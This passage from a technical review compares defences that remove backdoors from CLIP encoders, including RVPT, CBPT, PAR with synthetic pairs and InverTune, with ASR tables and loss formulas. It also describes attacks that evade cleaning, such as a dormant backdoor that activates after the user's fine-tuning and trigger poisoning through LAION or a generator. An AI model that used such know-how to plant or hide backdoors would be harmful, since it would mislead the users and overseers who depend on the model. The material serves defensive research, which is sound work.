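Results on OpenAI's model are less clear. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) poisoned its ViT-B/32 version by fine-tuning it on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of which contained triggers. A linear classifier on this frozen encoder had an ASR of 3.1% for BadNet, 5.5% for Blended and 0.7% for WaNet, but 99.7% for BadCLIP.

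The timing of the poisoning might explain the difference, since Bansal and colleagues' encoder learned the trigger during pretraining. A short round of fine-tuning may move triggered images towards captions about bananas without moving them close to photographs of bananas, and only the photographs matter to a linear classifier. BadCLIP fits this account, since its trigger was chosen to resemble both the captions and the photographs. But the two experiments also used different kinds of encoder, and no one has tested the explanation directly.

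The low ASRs also make the linear classifier look safer than it was. It labelled 59.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 28.0% of images with the BadNet trigger and 14.9% of those with the Blended trigger. The triggers still badly disrupted the image vectors, but the misclassified images ended up in classes other than "banana".

### Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT), also freezes every original weight, but it changes the computation inside the image encoder. A Vision Transformer represents a picture as a list of vectors, one for each tile plus a summary vector, and updates the list in each layer. RVPT adds 50 extra vectors, called prompts, to the list in each of the last nine of ViT-B/32's twelve layers. Training adjusts only these prompts, which contain about 340,000 numbers, or 0.27% of the number of weights in the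 model.

Tuning such prompts on labelled images alone doesn't work. It left BadCLIP with an ASR of 98.1%, since clean images lack the trigger. RVPT therefore adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}} = \frac{1}{L-D}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos\left(c_i^{d}, \sigma_i^{d}\right)$$

L is the number of layers, and D is the number of early layers without prompts, which is 3 by default. For image i at layer d, c is the summary vector with the prompts in place, and σ is the same vector in the original poisoned encoder. The loss falls as the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls. With the default α of 2, an image whose average cosine similarity across the layers is 0.9 adds 1.8 to the loss, and one whose average is −0.5 subtracts 1.

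The cross-entropy term counteracts this because it still compares each image with a caption for each class, so the prompts have to preserve whatever the encoder needs to tell the classes apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that the encoder then keeps only the features that help with the task and loses its response to the trigger. PAR rests on a similar idea, but it changes the weights and needs captions to restore the model, whereas RVPT needs only labels.

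Zhang and colleagues used 16 images per class, which makes 16,000 for ImageNet, and compared the result with CleanCLIP on 250,000 CC3M pairs.

| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP, 250,000 pairs | RVPT, 16,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 82.7% | 23.8% | 0.05% |
| Blended | 98.5% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| SSBA | 60.0% | 15.6% | 0.01% |
| WaNet | 87.2% | 11.1% | 0.03% |
| TrojVQA | 99.8% | 85.6% | 0.11% |
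| BadCLIP | 99.8% | 89.7% | 2.76% |

*ASR on ImageNet for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Clean accuracy was 61–63% before cleaning, 58–59% after CleanCLIP and 62–63% after RVPT.*

Unlike the linear classifier, RVPT also restored accuracy on triggered images. It labelled 53.9% of BadCLIP's triggered images correctly, close to a never-poisoned model's 55.3%. The ASR also stayed below 4% on the larger ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 encoders for the three attacks Zhang and colleagues tested on them.

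The comparison with CleanCLIP somewhat favors RVPT. Zhang and colleagues chose CleanCLIP's learning rates to preserve accuracy, and other groups have removed much more of the BadCLIP backdoor by running CleanCLIP on harsher schedules. Zhang and colleagues also tested on ImageNet, the source of RVPT's labelled images, which gave RVPT an advantage in clean accuracy that CleanCLIP could not get from CC3M pairs.

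Another experiment helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the repelling term. Its results match those for BadCLIP in the main comparison, so the attack was probably BadCLIP.

| Clean data | Part of the model that changes | ASR without the repelling term | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Whole image encoder | 10.1% | 0% |
| CC3M pairs | Whole model | 92.5% | 18.2% |
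| ImageNet labels | Visual prompts only | 98.1% | 2.8% |

Prompts tuned on labelled images without the repelling term left the backdoor almost intact. With the repelling term, image-caption pairs removed most of a backdoor that had survived the ordinary CLIP loss, although clean accuracy ended at 54.7%, about seven points lower than with RVPT. Labels did better than pairs in both cases where the whole encoder changed, but testing on ImageNet favours labels. The size of the change to the encoder seems to matter at least as much as the type of data.

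Very small trusted sets also worked. One image per class (1,000 in total) brought the ASR of BadNet and Blended close to 0%. BadCLIP needed eight per class to fall below 5%, and 32 per class did no better than 16. On OxfordPets, which contains photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, tuning on 16 images per class (592 in total) left an ASR between 0.3% and 1.6% for the three attacks tested.

The defender doesn't need pictures of the attacker's target, which is useful because the target is normally unknown. With all banana images removed from the ImageNet sample, BadCLIP's ASR was 3.4%, only slightly above the 2.8% with them included.

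Zhang and colleagues also tuned the prompts on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on four variants of ImageNet: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (art and cartoons), and ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong).

| Test set | BadCLIP ASR after RVPT | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.4% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
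| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.7% | 40.2% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 6.8% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 12.8% | 30.8% | 16.8% |

The defence mostly carried over, but clean accuracy did not, falling by almost half on ImageNet-A. This suggests some of the features RVPT discarded as irrelevant to ordinary photographs were useful for unusual ones.

### Class-wise prompt tuning

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Its method, Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), replaces the words around each class name with four learned vectors, using a separate set for each class. Instead of "a photo of a banana", the text encoder receives the four vectors for bananas followed by the word "banana".

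The idea comes from plotting the image vectors of a model poisoned with BadCLIP. Triggered images landed in the region that the model labels "banana", but they remained clearly separate from real bananas. Moving the boundary between the classes could therefore exclude the triggered images and keep the real bananas. In zero-shot classification, the text vectors determine that boundary.

CBPT has to guess where the triggered images would be, because the defender doesn't have any. It alternates between two steps.

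For each clean image, the method first picks a stand-in for the attacker's target, namely the wrong class that the model considers most likely. It then searches for a small change δ to the image x that minimises

$$\langle I(x+\delta),\, I(x)\rangle - \langle I(x+\delta),\, I(x_{\text{pos}})\rangle$$

where I(x) is the vector of image x and x_pos is a real image of the stand-in class. The search pushes the altered image away from its original and towards the other class, much as a trigger would. Kong and colleagues chose the x_pos farthest from the starting image, and this choice turned out to be important. BadCLIP's ASR after cleaning was 0.5% with the farthest image, 7.6% with a random one and 24.7% with the closest one.

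Next, the method adjusts the class vectors with the altered images. One loss trains the model to label both the original and the altered image correctly. Another makes the class probabilities of the altered image match those of the original. A third penalises confidence in the stand-in class y′:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log\left(1 - p(y' \mid x+\delta)\right)$$

If the model assigns a 90% probability to "wolf" for an altered photograph of a dog, this loss is 2.3. At 10%, the loss is about 0.1.

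Kong and colleagues used 16 labelled images for each ImageNet class, again 16,000 in all, to clean OpenAI's ResNet-50 model.

| Attack | No cleaning | CLIP loss only | CleanCLIP | CBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.5% | 43.5% | 19.4% | 0.08% |
| Blended | 97.6% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 0.32% |
| SIG | 77.7% | 35.1% | 18.4% | 0.97% |
| SSBA | 41.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.17% |
| WaNet | 86.0% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.35% |
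| TrojVQA | 97.9% | 83.1% | 45.8% | 0.27% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 0.54% |

*ASR on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was between 57.7% and 59.3% in every case.*

The average ASR fell from 85.2% to 0.4%, and average clean accuracy did not change. The size of the improvement over CleanCLIP is harder to judge. The main paper describes only one clean dataset, the 16,000 ImageNet images, so CleanCLIP may have had far less data here than the 250,000 pairs it usually gets on this model. CleanCLIP also lost only about one point of accuracy, which suggests a gentle fine-tuning schedule.

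Kong and colleagues also tried one, two, four and eight images per class, and report that one was enough to remove BadCLIP effectively. They tested the tuned vectors on the same four ImageNet variants as Zhang and colleagues. The ASR rose by 0.12 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, compared with 2.6 points for CleanCLIP and 3.3 for fine-tuning with the CLIP loss.

Neither RVPT nor CBPT has been tested on BadNet-Stripes, the striped patch that survived both CleanCLIP and PAR on most encoders, so their near-zero ASRs might not hold for it. CBPT removed the SIG overlay, but overlays have generally been easier to remove than patches.

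### Is the encoder clean, or only one use of it?

All these ASRs come from classifying images into a fixed list of classes. Whether the backdoor still works when the model is used for other tasks depends on which part of the model the defender changed.

| Method | What changes | What remains of the poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | All weights of the image encoder | Little, judging by the distances between clean and triggered images |
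| Linear classifier | One new output layer | All of it |
| RVPT | Prompts inside the image encoder | All weights, though the prompts alter what they produce |
| CBPT | Text vectors for each class | All of it |

This limitation is severe for CBPT because its tuned vectors cover only the classes they were tuned for. They still apply in its cross-domain test because the four ImageNet variants used there draw their classes from ImageNet's own list. For a new list, such as breeds of cattle, the user would have to tune new vectors or go back to ordinary captions, with which the poisoned image encoder would behave as it did before.

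The usual backdoors do seem to be in the image encoder. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) combined clean and poisoned encoders from CLIP models and tested them on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes. A model with BadCLIP's poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder assigned 99.9% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 9.9%, about what guessing would give, for a model with a clean image encoder and BadCLIP's poisoned text encoder. Two other attacks that poison the image side gave nearly the same results.

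They also found that all three backdoors worked almost every time in classifiers built on a poisoned model's frozen image features, but almost never when the same model was used for image-text retrieval. However, when Zhang and colleagues planted a triggered picture among the images to be searched, it appeared in the top ten results for 74.7% of captions about the target class. A defender who tests only one use may therefore miss a backdoor that matters in another.

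RVPT has better evidence that its cleaning carries over beyond a single list of classes. The prompts tuned on ImageNet also worked, with no further training, on OxfordPets and on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects and animals. The ASR was between 0.5% and 2.9% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet. Cleaning lowered clean accuracy by up to two points on OxfordPets and by three to four points on Caltech101. Zhang and colleagues did not include BadCLIP in this test.

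They also connected a poisoned CLIP encoder to LLaVA-1.5 and had the model caption pictures. The attacker's target appeared in 95.1% of the captions for triggered images before cleaning, 23.0% after CleanCLIP and none after RVPT. RVPT also made the captions worse. Their BLEU score, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 6.2 to 4.5, and CleanCLIP lowered it about as much. A never-poisoned model scored 7.7.

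However, RVPT's protection lies entirely in the prompts. If someone copies the model's weights without them, the copy contains the original backdoor.

An untreated backdoor can still work when the user applies the encoder to a new task. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests a poisoned CLIP model on photographs of German traffic signs. With no defence, the attack success rate was above 99% both for zero-shot classification and for a linear classifier trained on the signs.

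### When the user's own fine-tuning helps the attacker

In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used CLIP to test whether users who fine-tune a downloaded model on their own labelled data will clean it by accident, as Bansal and colleagues' supervised results might suggest. They found two problems with this assumption.

Li and colleagues used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder as their default model, and the user had 16 labelled images per class. The user fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Li and colleagues measured the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning for two standard attacks and for a new one that they designed to stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. They prepared the attacks with ImageNet, and the user fine-tuned on one of five other datasets.

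| User's dataset | BadNet: before → after | Blended: before → after | Dormant Backdoor: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.2% → 4.5% | 100.0% → 28.7% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% → 20.6% | 99.9% → 32.9% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Food101 | 99.8% → 40.2% | 98.8% → 44.8% | 0.6% → 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% → 57.0% | 99.0% → 86.2% | 0.1% → 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% → 63.6% | 99.2% → 64.6% | 0.2% → 99.7% |

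Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the standard backdoors, but far less reliably than Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggest. On OxfordPets, the Blended attack still worked on 86% of triggered images. Most of the gap is probably because LoRA changes the model much less than retraining the whole encoder at a high learning rate. A user who makes only small changes to the model to preserve its abilities may well leave the backdoor working.

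With the new attack, the trigger did almost nothing in the downloaded model but worked nearly every time after fine-tuning on clean data, the reverse of the expected effect. The ASR was still 96.5% when the user fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, the tests of different fine-tuning methods appear to come from a setting that was easier for the attacker, who had prepared the backdoor with other Caltech101 classes.

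Li and colleagues also list CleanCLIP among seven defences that their attack evaded, but they report only a pass or a fail. They don't give the ASR after a user cleans the model with CleanCLIP and then fine-tunes it, which would be more useful. They don't test RVPT or CBPT either, so it isn't known whether tuning with a repelling term would remove this kind of backdoor or activate it.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide* that the attack success rate (ASR) of four earlier attacks of this type often fell to 1–3% when the user fine-tuned the whole model on a very different kind of data. Their own new attack still worked after such fine-tuning, even on a CLIP encoder, which was harder to backdoor than a ResNet-50.

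## Can synthetic image-caption pairs replace real ones?

Labelled images suit a defender who wants CLIP for a single task, but keeping its ability to match any picture with any caption takes image-caption pairs. Because 250,000 trusted pairs are hard to find, Singh and colleagues tried using synthetic ones with PAR. These left two backdoors much weaker than the same number of real CC3M pairs did, but they also lowered ImageNet accuracy by several more points, so part of the improvement may only reflect harsher cleaning.

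### How SynthCLIP makes its pairs

Singh and colleagues took their pairs from a dataset that Hammoud, Itani and colleagues built for *SynthCLIP* (2024) to test whether a CLIP model can learn from generated data alone. The pipeline starts with more than 500,000 concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia, such as "cat" or "Eiffel Tower". For each concept, the language model Mistral-7B writes a caption of at most 15 words describing a scene around it. Captions often mention common concepts besides their own, such as a tree in a caption about a bird, so a sampling step favours captions that mention rare concepts. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, then generates an image for each remaining caption.

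Hammoud and colleagues released 30 million synthetic image-caption pairs. Generating each image took 0.9 seconds on one A100 GPU, so 250,000 images would take about 63 hours, not counting the captions. A defender can avoid this generation time by downloading the released pairs.

Synthetic pairs could serve as a trusted set because an attacker who hides triggered pictures in a web collection has no direct way to add them to a generated one. Each picture is also generated from its own caption, whereas the usual poisoned pair joins a caption about, for example, bananas to a picture of something else. Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out things the caption mentions, such as a bench, so the match is imperfect. When Hammoud and colleagues had another model write new captions for the generated pictures, image retrieval improved by 9.6 points.

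Their tests of models trained from scratch also suggest what to expect from cleaning with these pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Average text-retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M (real) | 3 million | 14.9% | 42.9% |
| Synthetic | 3 million | 9.5% | 46.0% |
| CC12M (real) | 8.8 million | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Synthetic | 8.8 million | 18.5% | 68.0% |
| Synthetic | 30 million | 30.5% | 77.1% |

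*CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. CC12M is a larger relative of CC3M.*

Models trained on the synthetic pairs classified ImageNet photographs much less accurately than models trained on the same number of real pairs, but they were about as good at finding the right caption for a picture. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difference between generated training images and real test images.

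### PAR with synthetic pairs on ViT-B/32

Singh and colleagues cleaned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model of two backdoors, the striped patch (BadNet-Stripes) and the overlaid word "Watermarked" (Blended-Text). They used the same threshold and training settings for real and synthetic pairs.

| Trigger | Trusted pairs | ImageNet CA | ImageNet ASR | COCO retrieval, clean | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
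| BadNet-Stripes | None (before cleaning) | 59.8% | 99.1% | 72.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 250,000 real | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0% | 3.7% | 69.4% | 8.8% |
| Blended-Text | None (before cleaning) | 59.3% | 99.8% | 71.8% | 99.8% |
| Blended-Text | 250,000 real | 56.1% | 37.3% | 70.2% | 45.4% |
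| Blended-Text | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5% | 5.9% | 70.2% | 15.1% |
| Blended-Text | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3% | 5.2% | 70.2% | 11.0% |

*The COCO columns count a caption as retrieved if it is among the model's five best matches for a picture.*

With 250,000 synthetic pairs instead of real ones, ImageNet accuracy was 4.4 and 6.6 points lower for the two triggers, while COCO retrieval was 1.5 points higher for one and unchanged for the other. Singh and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images hurt ImageNet accuracy because they are too unlike the pretraining data, and that the synthetic captions help COCO retrieval because they are better than CC3M's. The results from training from scratch fit both explanations.

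### Do synthetic pairs clean better at the same accuracy?

PAR can nearly always remove more of a backdoor if the defender gives up more accuracy, so a fair comparison of real and synthetic pairs would hold accuracy constant. Singh and colleagues come closest to this on ResNet-50. They varied PAR's threshold on a model backdoored with the striped patch and plotted attack success rate against clean accuracy, once with real pairs and once with synthetic ones. PAR could remove the backdoor completely with either kind of data, and the two curves looked similar, though clean accuracy was slightly lower with synthetic pairs.

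They did not plot the same curves for ViT-B/32, but they did raise the threshold there with real pairs.

| Trusted pairs | Threshold | ImageNet CA | ImageNet ASR | COCO retrieval, clean | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real | 2.15 | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| 250,000 real | 2.25 | 53.4% | 44.2% | 68.6% | 48.8% |
| 250,000 real | 2.3 | 52.3% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 42.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic | 2.15 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |

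*BadNet-Stripes on ViT-B/32.*

With real pairs, the ASR fell by about 4.5 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy lost. If that rate held down to 50.0% accuracy, real pairs would leave an ASR of about 30%, twice what the synthetic pairs left. But the rate may not hold, since in the CleanCLIP learning-rate sweep on ResNet-50 the ASR fell by as much as 14 points for each point of accuracy lost. At that rate, real pairs would leave an ASR of about 8%, and synthetic pairs would have no advantage. Settling the question on ImageNet therefore requires a run on real pairs that also ends at 50% accuracy.

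Synthetic pairs have a clearer advantage on COCO. At every threshold, they left a lower ASR and higher clean retrieval than real pairs did. For Blended-Text, clean retrieval was 70.2% with both, but the ASR was 45.4% with real pairs and 15.1% with synthetic ones. At least for this encoder, there is some reason to prefer synthetic pairs if CLIP will be used to search photos by caption, but not if it will be used for zero-shot classification.

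It is unclear why synthetic pairs would remove more of a backdoor at the same threshold. The real trusted pairs and the poisoned pairs both came from CC3M, so recovering on CC3M might move the model back toward its poisoned state. Liang and colleagues' CleanCLIP runs give this idea mixed support. Switching from CC3M to SBU pairs lowered ImageNet accuracy about as much as the synthetic pairs did here for the striped patch, so the loss may come from leaving CC3M rather than from using generated images. But on average the switch removed no more of the backdoors. Nobody has run PAR with real pairs from another source.

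### What doubling the synthetic set changed

With 500,000 synthetic pairs instead of 250,000, the ASR of the striped patch fell from 15.9% to 3.7%, while the ASR of Blended-Text hardly changed on ImageNet. As in the tests with real pairs, the larger set also brought more updates, about 2,440 instead of 1,220, so either the extra data or the extra updates could explain the fall.

The changes in clean accuracy hint that the additional updates mattered. In PAR's test with real pairs, accuracy rose by four to five points as the set grew from 100,000 to 250,000. With more synthetic pairs, it fell by two points on the striped patch, and clean retrieval on COCO fell by 1.6. That looks more like the effect of longer training, which also lowered accuracy in the CleanCLIP sweep. PAR keeps its learning rate relatively high for the first half of the run, so doubling the updates also doubles the time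 spent training at a high rate. Training on 250,000 synthetic pairs for 20 epochs would show whether the additional pairs contributed anything. If they didn't, a defender could skip generating them.

Adding real pairs might be more useful. When Hammoud and colleagues continued training their 30-million-pair synthetic model on real CC12M data for five epochs, its zero-shot accuracy rose from 30.5% to 34.4%, slightly above the 33.6% of a model trained on all of CC12M. They used 500,000 real pairs according to their results table, but a million according to their text. A defender with a modest set of real pairs could try cleaning with synthetic pairs first, then using the real ones to recover accuracy. Singh and colleagues did not test a mixture of synthetic and real pairs.

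### Other work on cleaning with generated data

Singh and colleagues appear to have published the only test of cleaning CLIP with generated image-caption pairs. The 2026 CVPR Findings version reports the same numbers, so it is not a second experiment. The evidence is therefore limited to one method, tested against two triggers on ViT-B/32 and one on ResNet-50, and each synthetic-data result comes from a single run.

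Synthetic data have worked for repairing other kinds of model. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) introduced FRED, which removes a model's backdoor using training-like samples reconstructed from the model itself instead of clean data. *Elijah* (2023) repairs diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. It removed the backdoor equally well with a tenth of the real data or the same amount of synthetic data. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) also found no significant difference between real and synthetic data for repairing diffusion models.

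These results apply only partly to CLIP. A backdoored diffusion model still generates normal images without the trigger, so it can supply its own clean data. CLIP can't generate data, so its defender needs a second model. Diff-Cleanse also first estimates the trigger and switches off the channels that respond to it, so the data mainly have to restore the model's quality.

A defender could also use a model to recaption real images from the web. Hammoud and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M's images with captions from LLaVA. Compared with training on the original captions, text retrieval improved by 19.5 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so keeping the images real helped more than generating images for real captions.

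New captions might turn poisoned pairs into useful ones for cleaning. A triggered photograph of a dog would get a caption about a dog, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger. This would not help against the label-consistent attack, because its pictures do show bananas and accurate captions would still link the trigger to them. Recaptioning could also fail if the captioner contains the suspect encoder, which could make it write the attacker's target into the new captions, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' test with LLaVA.

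### Can the defender trust the generator?

Synthetic pairs reduce the need to trust CC3M, but the defender now has to trust Stable Diffusion and Mistral-7B. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures and captions from LAION, a public index of web data that also supplied the training pairs for many open CLIP models. Singh and colleagues point out that other researchers have gained control of a fraction of one LAION dataset at low cost. An attacker who did the same could put one trigger into both the CLIP checkpoint and the generator that a defender uses to clean it.

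PAR's experiment does not cover this case. Singh and colleagues planted the backdoors in their own copies of OpenAI's model, so there was no reason to expect Stable Diffusion to associate stripes with bananas.

A generator can pick up a trigger from ordinary poisoned data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after adding a BadNet-style trigger to 10% of the images and labelling those images as garbage trucks. Of 1,000 images the model then generated from garbage truck prompts, 73.4% contained the trigger, 54% with something other than a garbage truck and 19.4% with a garbage truck. For other prompts, image quality was about the same as that of a model trained on clean data, so a defender who checked a random sample might notice nothing.

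This is the worst case for cleaning, because the trigger appears in exactly the pairs whose captions name the attacker's target. If one caption in 5,000 mentions a banana, a set of 250,000 pairs would contain 50 such captions and, at Pan and colleagues' rate, about 37 triggered pictures.

Singh and colleagues tested a similar amount of contamination with real data by adding 50 poisoned images to the 250,000 trusted pairs and running PAR on the ResNet-50 model with the Blended-Stripes backdoor. PAR still removed most of the backdoor, lowering the ASR from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when the trusted set was pure. Clean accuracy ended at 50.8% instead of 53.5%.

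Pan and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 1% to 20%, far above the hundredths of a percent that an attacker might manage in a web-scale dataset, and it is not known how strongly a trigger would show up at such low rates. At 1%, most of the extra triggered pictures showed the requested object. Pan and colleagues also report that classifiers suffered less from the backdoor when trained on pictures from a lightly poisoned generator than when trained directly on the poisoned data. These results are somewhat reassuring, although the label-consistent attack also uses pictures that show the correct object along with the trigger.

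Other generator backdoors probably matter less here. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), the attacker changes both the training data and the training procedure, and the model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. A defender who supplies the starting noise would be very unlikely to activate the backdoor. The attack in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) makes the generator add a chosen logo to objects such as backpacks, even under ordinary prompts. If the same logo were the trigger in a CLIP model, it would appear with many different captions, which might help break its link with the target. Nobody has tested either attack against CLIP cleaning.

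A defender can lower the risk by choosing a generator whose training data have little in common with the suspect checkpoint's, but this protects less against triggers that ordinary pictures already contain. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built a backdoor from such patterns. It passed from one image classifier to another with a success rate of at least 94% when the second learned to imitate the first on synthetic images alone. The danger is smaller when cleaning CLIP, which doesn't involve copying the suspect model's answers, but a defender still can't assume that untampered pictures are safe.

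## Does locating the backdoor first reduce the data needed?

CleanCLIP and PAR change the whole model without first locating the backdoor, and they rely on trusted pairs, up to 250,000 in most tests, to keep or restore the model's ability to match pictures with captions. A defender who has estimated the attacker's target or the trigger can make a much narrower change, which should leave less to restore. In published tests, such repairs used as few as 64 clean images or 1,500 triggered pairs for training. However, finding the backdoor also takes data, and some methods need the trigger itself or a clean copy of the model.

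### How InverTune finds and removes a backdoor

In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repair a CLIP model in three steps, without knowing the trigger or the target.

The first step guesses the target label. The method searches for one faint change r that, when added to every image, makes the model misclassify as many of them as possible. For an image x of class y, with I and T for image and text vectors, the search maximises the average of

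$$\max_{k\neq y}\,\langle I(x+r),\,T_k\rangle-\langle I(x+r),\,T_y\rangle$$

while keeping r small. Nothing in this formula favours a particular wrong class. But a backdoor makes it unusually easy to push images towards the attacker's target, so most of the altered images should end up there. The method counts how often the model predicts each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with and without the change, and picks the class with the largest increase.

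When Sun and colleagues used BadCLIP to plant a backdoor with the target "mushroom", the model gave that label to 6 of 50,000 ordinary images and to 48,623 of the altered ones. The other five attacks increased predictions of "mushroom" by less, but that label still had the largest increase each time. The margin was smallest for WaNet, where predictions of "mushroom" rose by 26.4 percentage points and those of "agaric", another ImageNet class for a kind of mushroom, rose by 26.0.

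The second step reconstructs a trigger for that label. It consists of a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = m\odot t + (1-m)\odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The search for m and t minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One pulls the triggered image towards the target's text and away from the other classes. The others keep the triggered image's vector close to the original's, keep the two images looking alike, and keep the mask small.

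A reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the real one to work. WaNet's real trigger warps the image, but a reconstructed pattern pasted on top activated the backdoor on 90.8% of images, compared with 96.2% for the warp. Across the six attacks, the reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images and the real ones on 80% to 98%.

The third step changes the neurons that react to the reconstructed trigger. The method compares the activations (the values that neurons output) for clean images and their triggered copies, and selects the layers where the average activation shifts most. In ResNet-50, only the last of four stages qualified. Its average activation shifted by 138% of its original size, compared with 14% to 18% in the other three. The method then sorts the neurons in that stage into two groups by how much they react, and changes only the more reactive group. The loss is

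$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}\lVert a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde{x})\rVert^2+\beta\,\big(\langle I(x),T(y)\rangle-\langle I^{\text{orig}}(x),T(y)\rangle\big)^2$$

where the sum runs over the selected neurons, a is a neuron's activation, and "orig" marks the model before repair. The first term makes the neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one. The second keeps each clean image as similar to its text as it was before.

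The weight β is 0.5 by default. With β at 0, clean accuracy (CA) fell to 0.1%. With β at 1.75, CA was 57.0%, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.7% instead of 0.5%. Locating the backdoor therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between high CA and low ASR, although it makes the trade-off much smaller.

This last step trains for 200 steps on a single batch of 64 clean images. The whole method uses 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set and takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card.

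### InverTune compared with CleanCLIP and PAR

Sun and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with 500,000 CC3M pairs, 0.3% of which carried the trigger. They gave CleanCLIP and PAR 500,000 clean CC3M pairs each, ten times as many examples as InverTune had.

| Attack | ASR, no cleaning | CleanCLIP: ASR | CleanCLIP: CA | PAR: ASR | PAR: CA | InverTune: ASR | InverTune: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
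| BadNet | 87.7% | 4.6% | 51.9% | 6.0% | 53.6% | 0.02% | 56.1% |
| Blended | 96.4% | 52.4% | 51.4% | 0.2% | 54.2% | 0.1% | 53.5% |
| SIG | 82.6% | 36.7% | 51.4% | 22.9% | 52.0% | 0.3% | 54.3% |
| WaNet | 96.2% | 25.0% | 51.5% | 4.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% | 5.2% | 55.3% | 2.3% | 54.3% | 1.0% | 55.8% |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% | 75.2% | 54.2% | 17.8% | 51.0% | 0.5% | 55.3% |

*Results on ImageNet. Clean accuracy before cleaning was 53.1% for BadEncoder, an attack that tampers with the image encoder without using captions, and 58–59% for the others.*

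InverTune left the lowest ASR in five of the six cases and practically tied with PAR on Blended, where PAR kept slightly more accuracy. The repair also worked on a task other than ImageNet classification. In COCO caption retrieval, BadCLIP put the target among the first ten results for 0.7% of triggered images after InverTune, 16.5% after PAR and 84.6% after CleanCLIP.

The gap may be exaggerated, because the two older methods did worse in Sun and colleagues' tests than in other studies. CleanCLIP left WaNet with an ASR of 25.0%, whereas Singh and colleagues brought it to 0.0% on the same encoder with half as many pairs. Sun and colleagues also lowered PAR's highest learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, because the original schedule didn't reproduce the published results on their larger dataset. A lower learning rate generally leaves more of a backdoor in place. But InverTune's advantage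 over both methods on BadCLIP is probably too large for the schedule alone to explain. On ViT-B/32, BadCLIP's ASR was 0.2% after InverTune, 76.4% after PAR and 79.4% after CleanCLIP. InverTune had an advantage on three of the four image encoders they tried. On the fourth, ResNet-101, PAR did about as well, leaving an ASR of 1.2% to InverTune's 1.0%.

InverTune was not tested on the striped patch that withstood CleanCLIP and PAR in Singh and colleagues' experiments. It might handle that patch well, because reconstructing a trigger doesn't depend on which patterns survive image distortions, but this is a guess.

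### Is a small amount of arbitrary clean data enough?

Sun and colleagues claim that their method needs "only a small amount of arbitrary clean data", and their experiments give this some support. Their clean images came from ImageNet and the poisoned pairs from CC3M, so the trusted set did not have to match the attacker's data. Accuracy across ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell by only about two to five points, even though a batch of 64 images can cover at most 64 of those classes.

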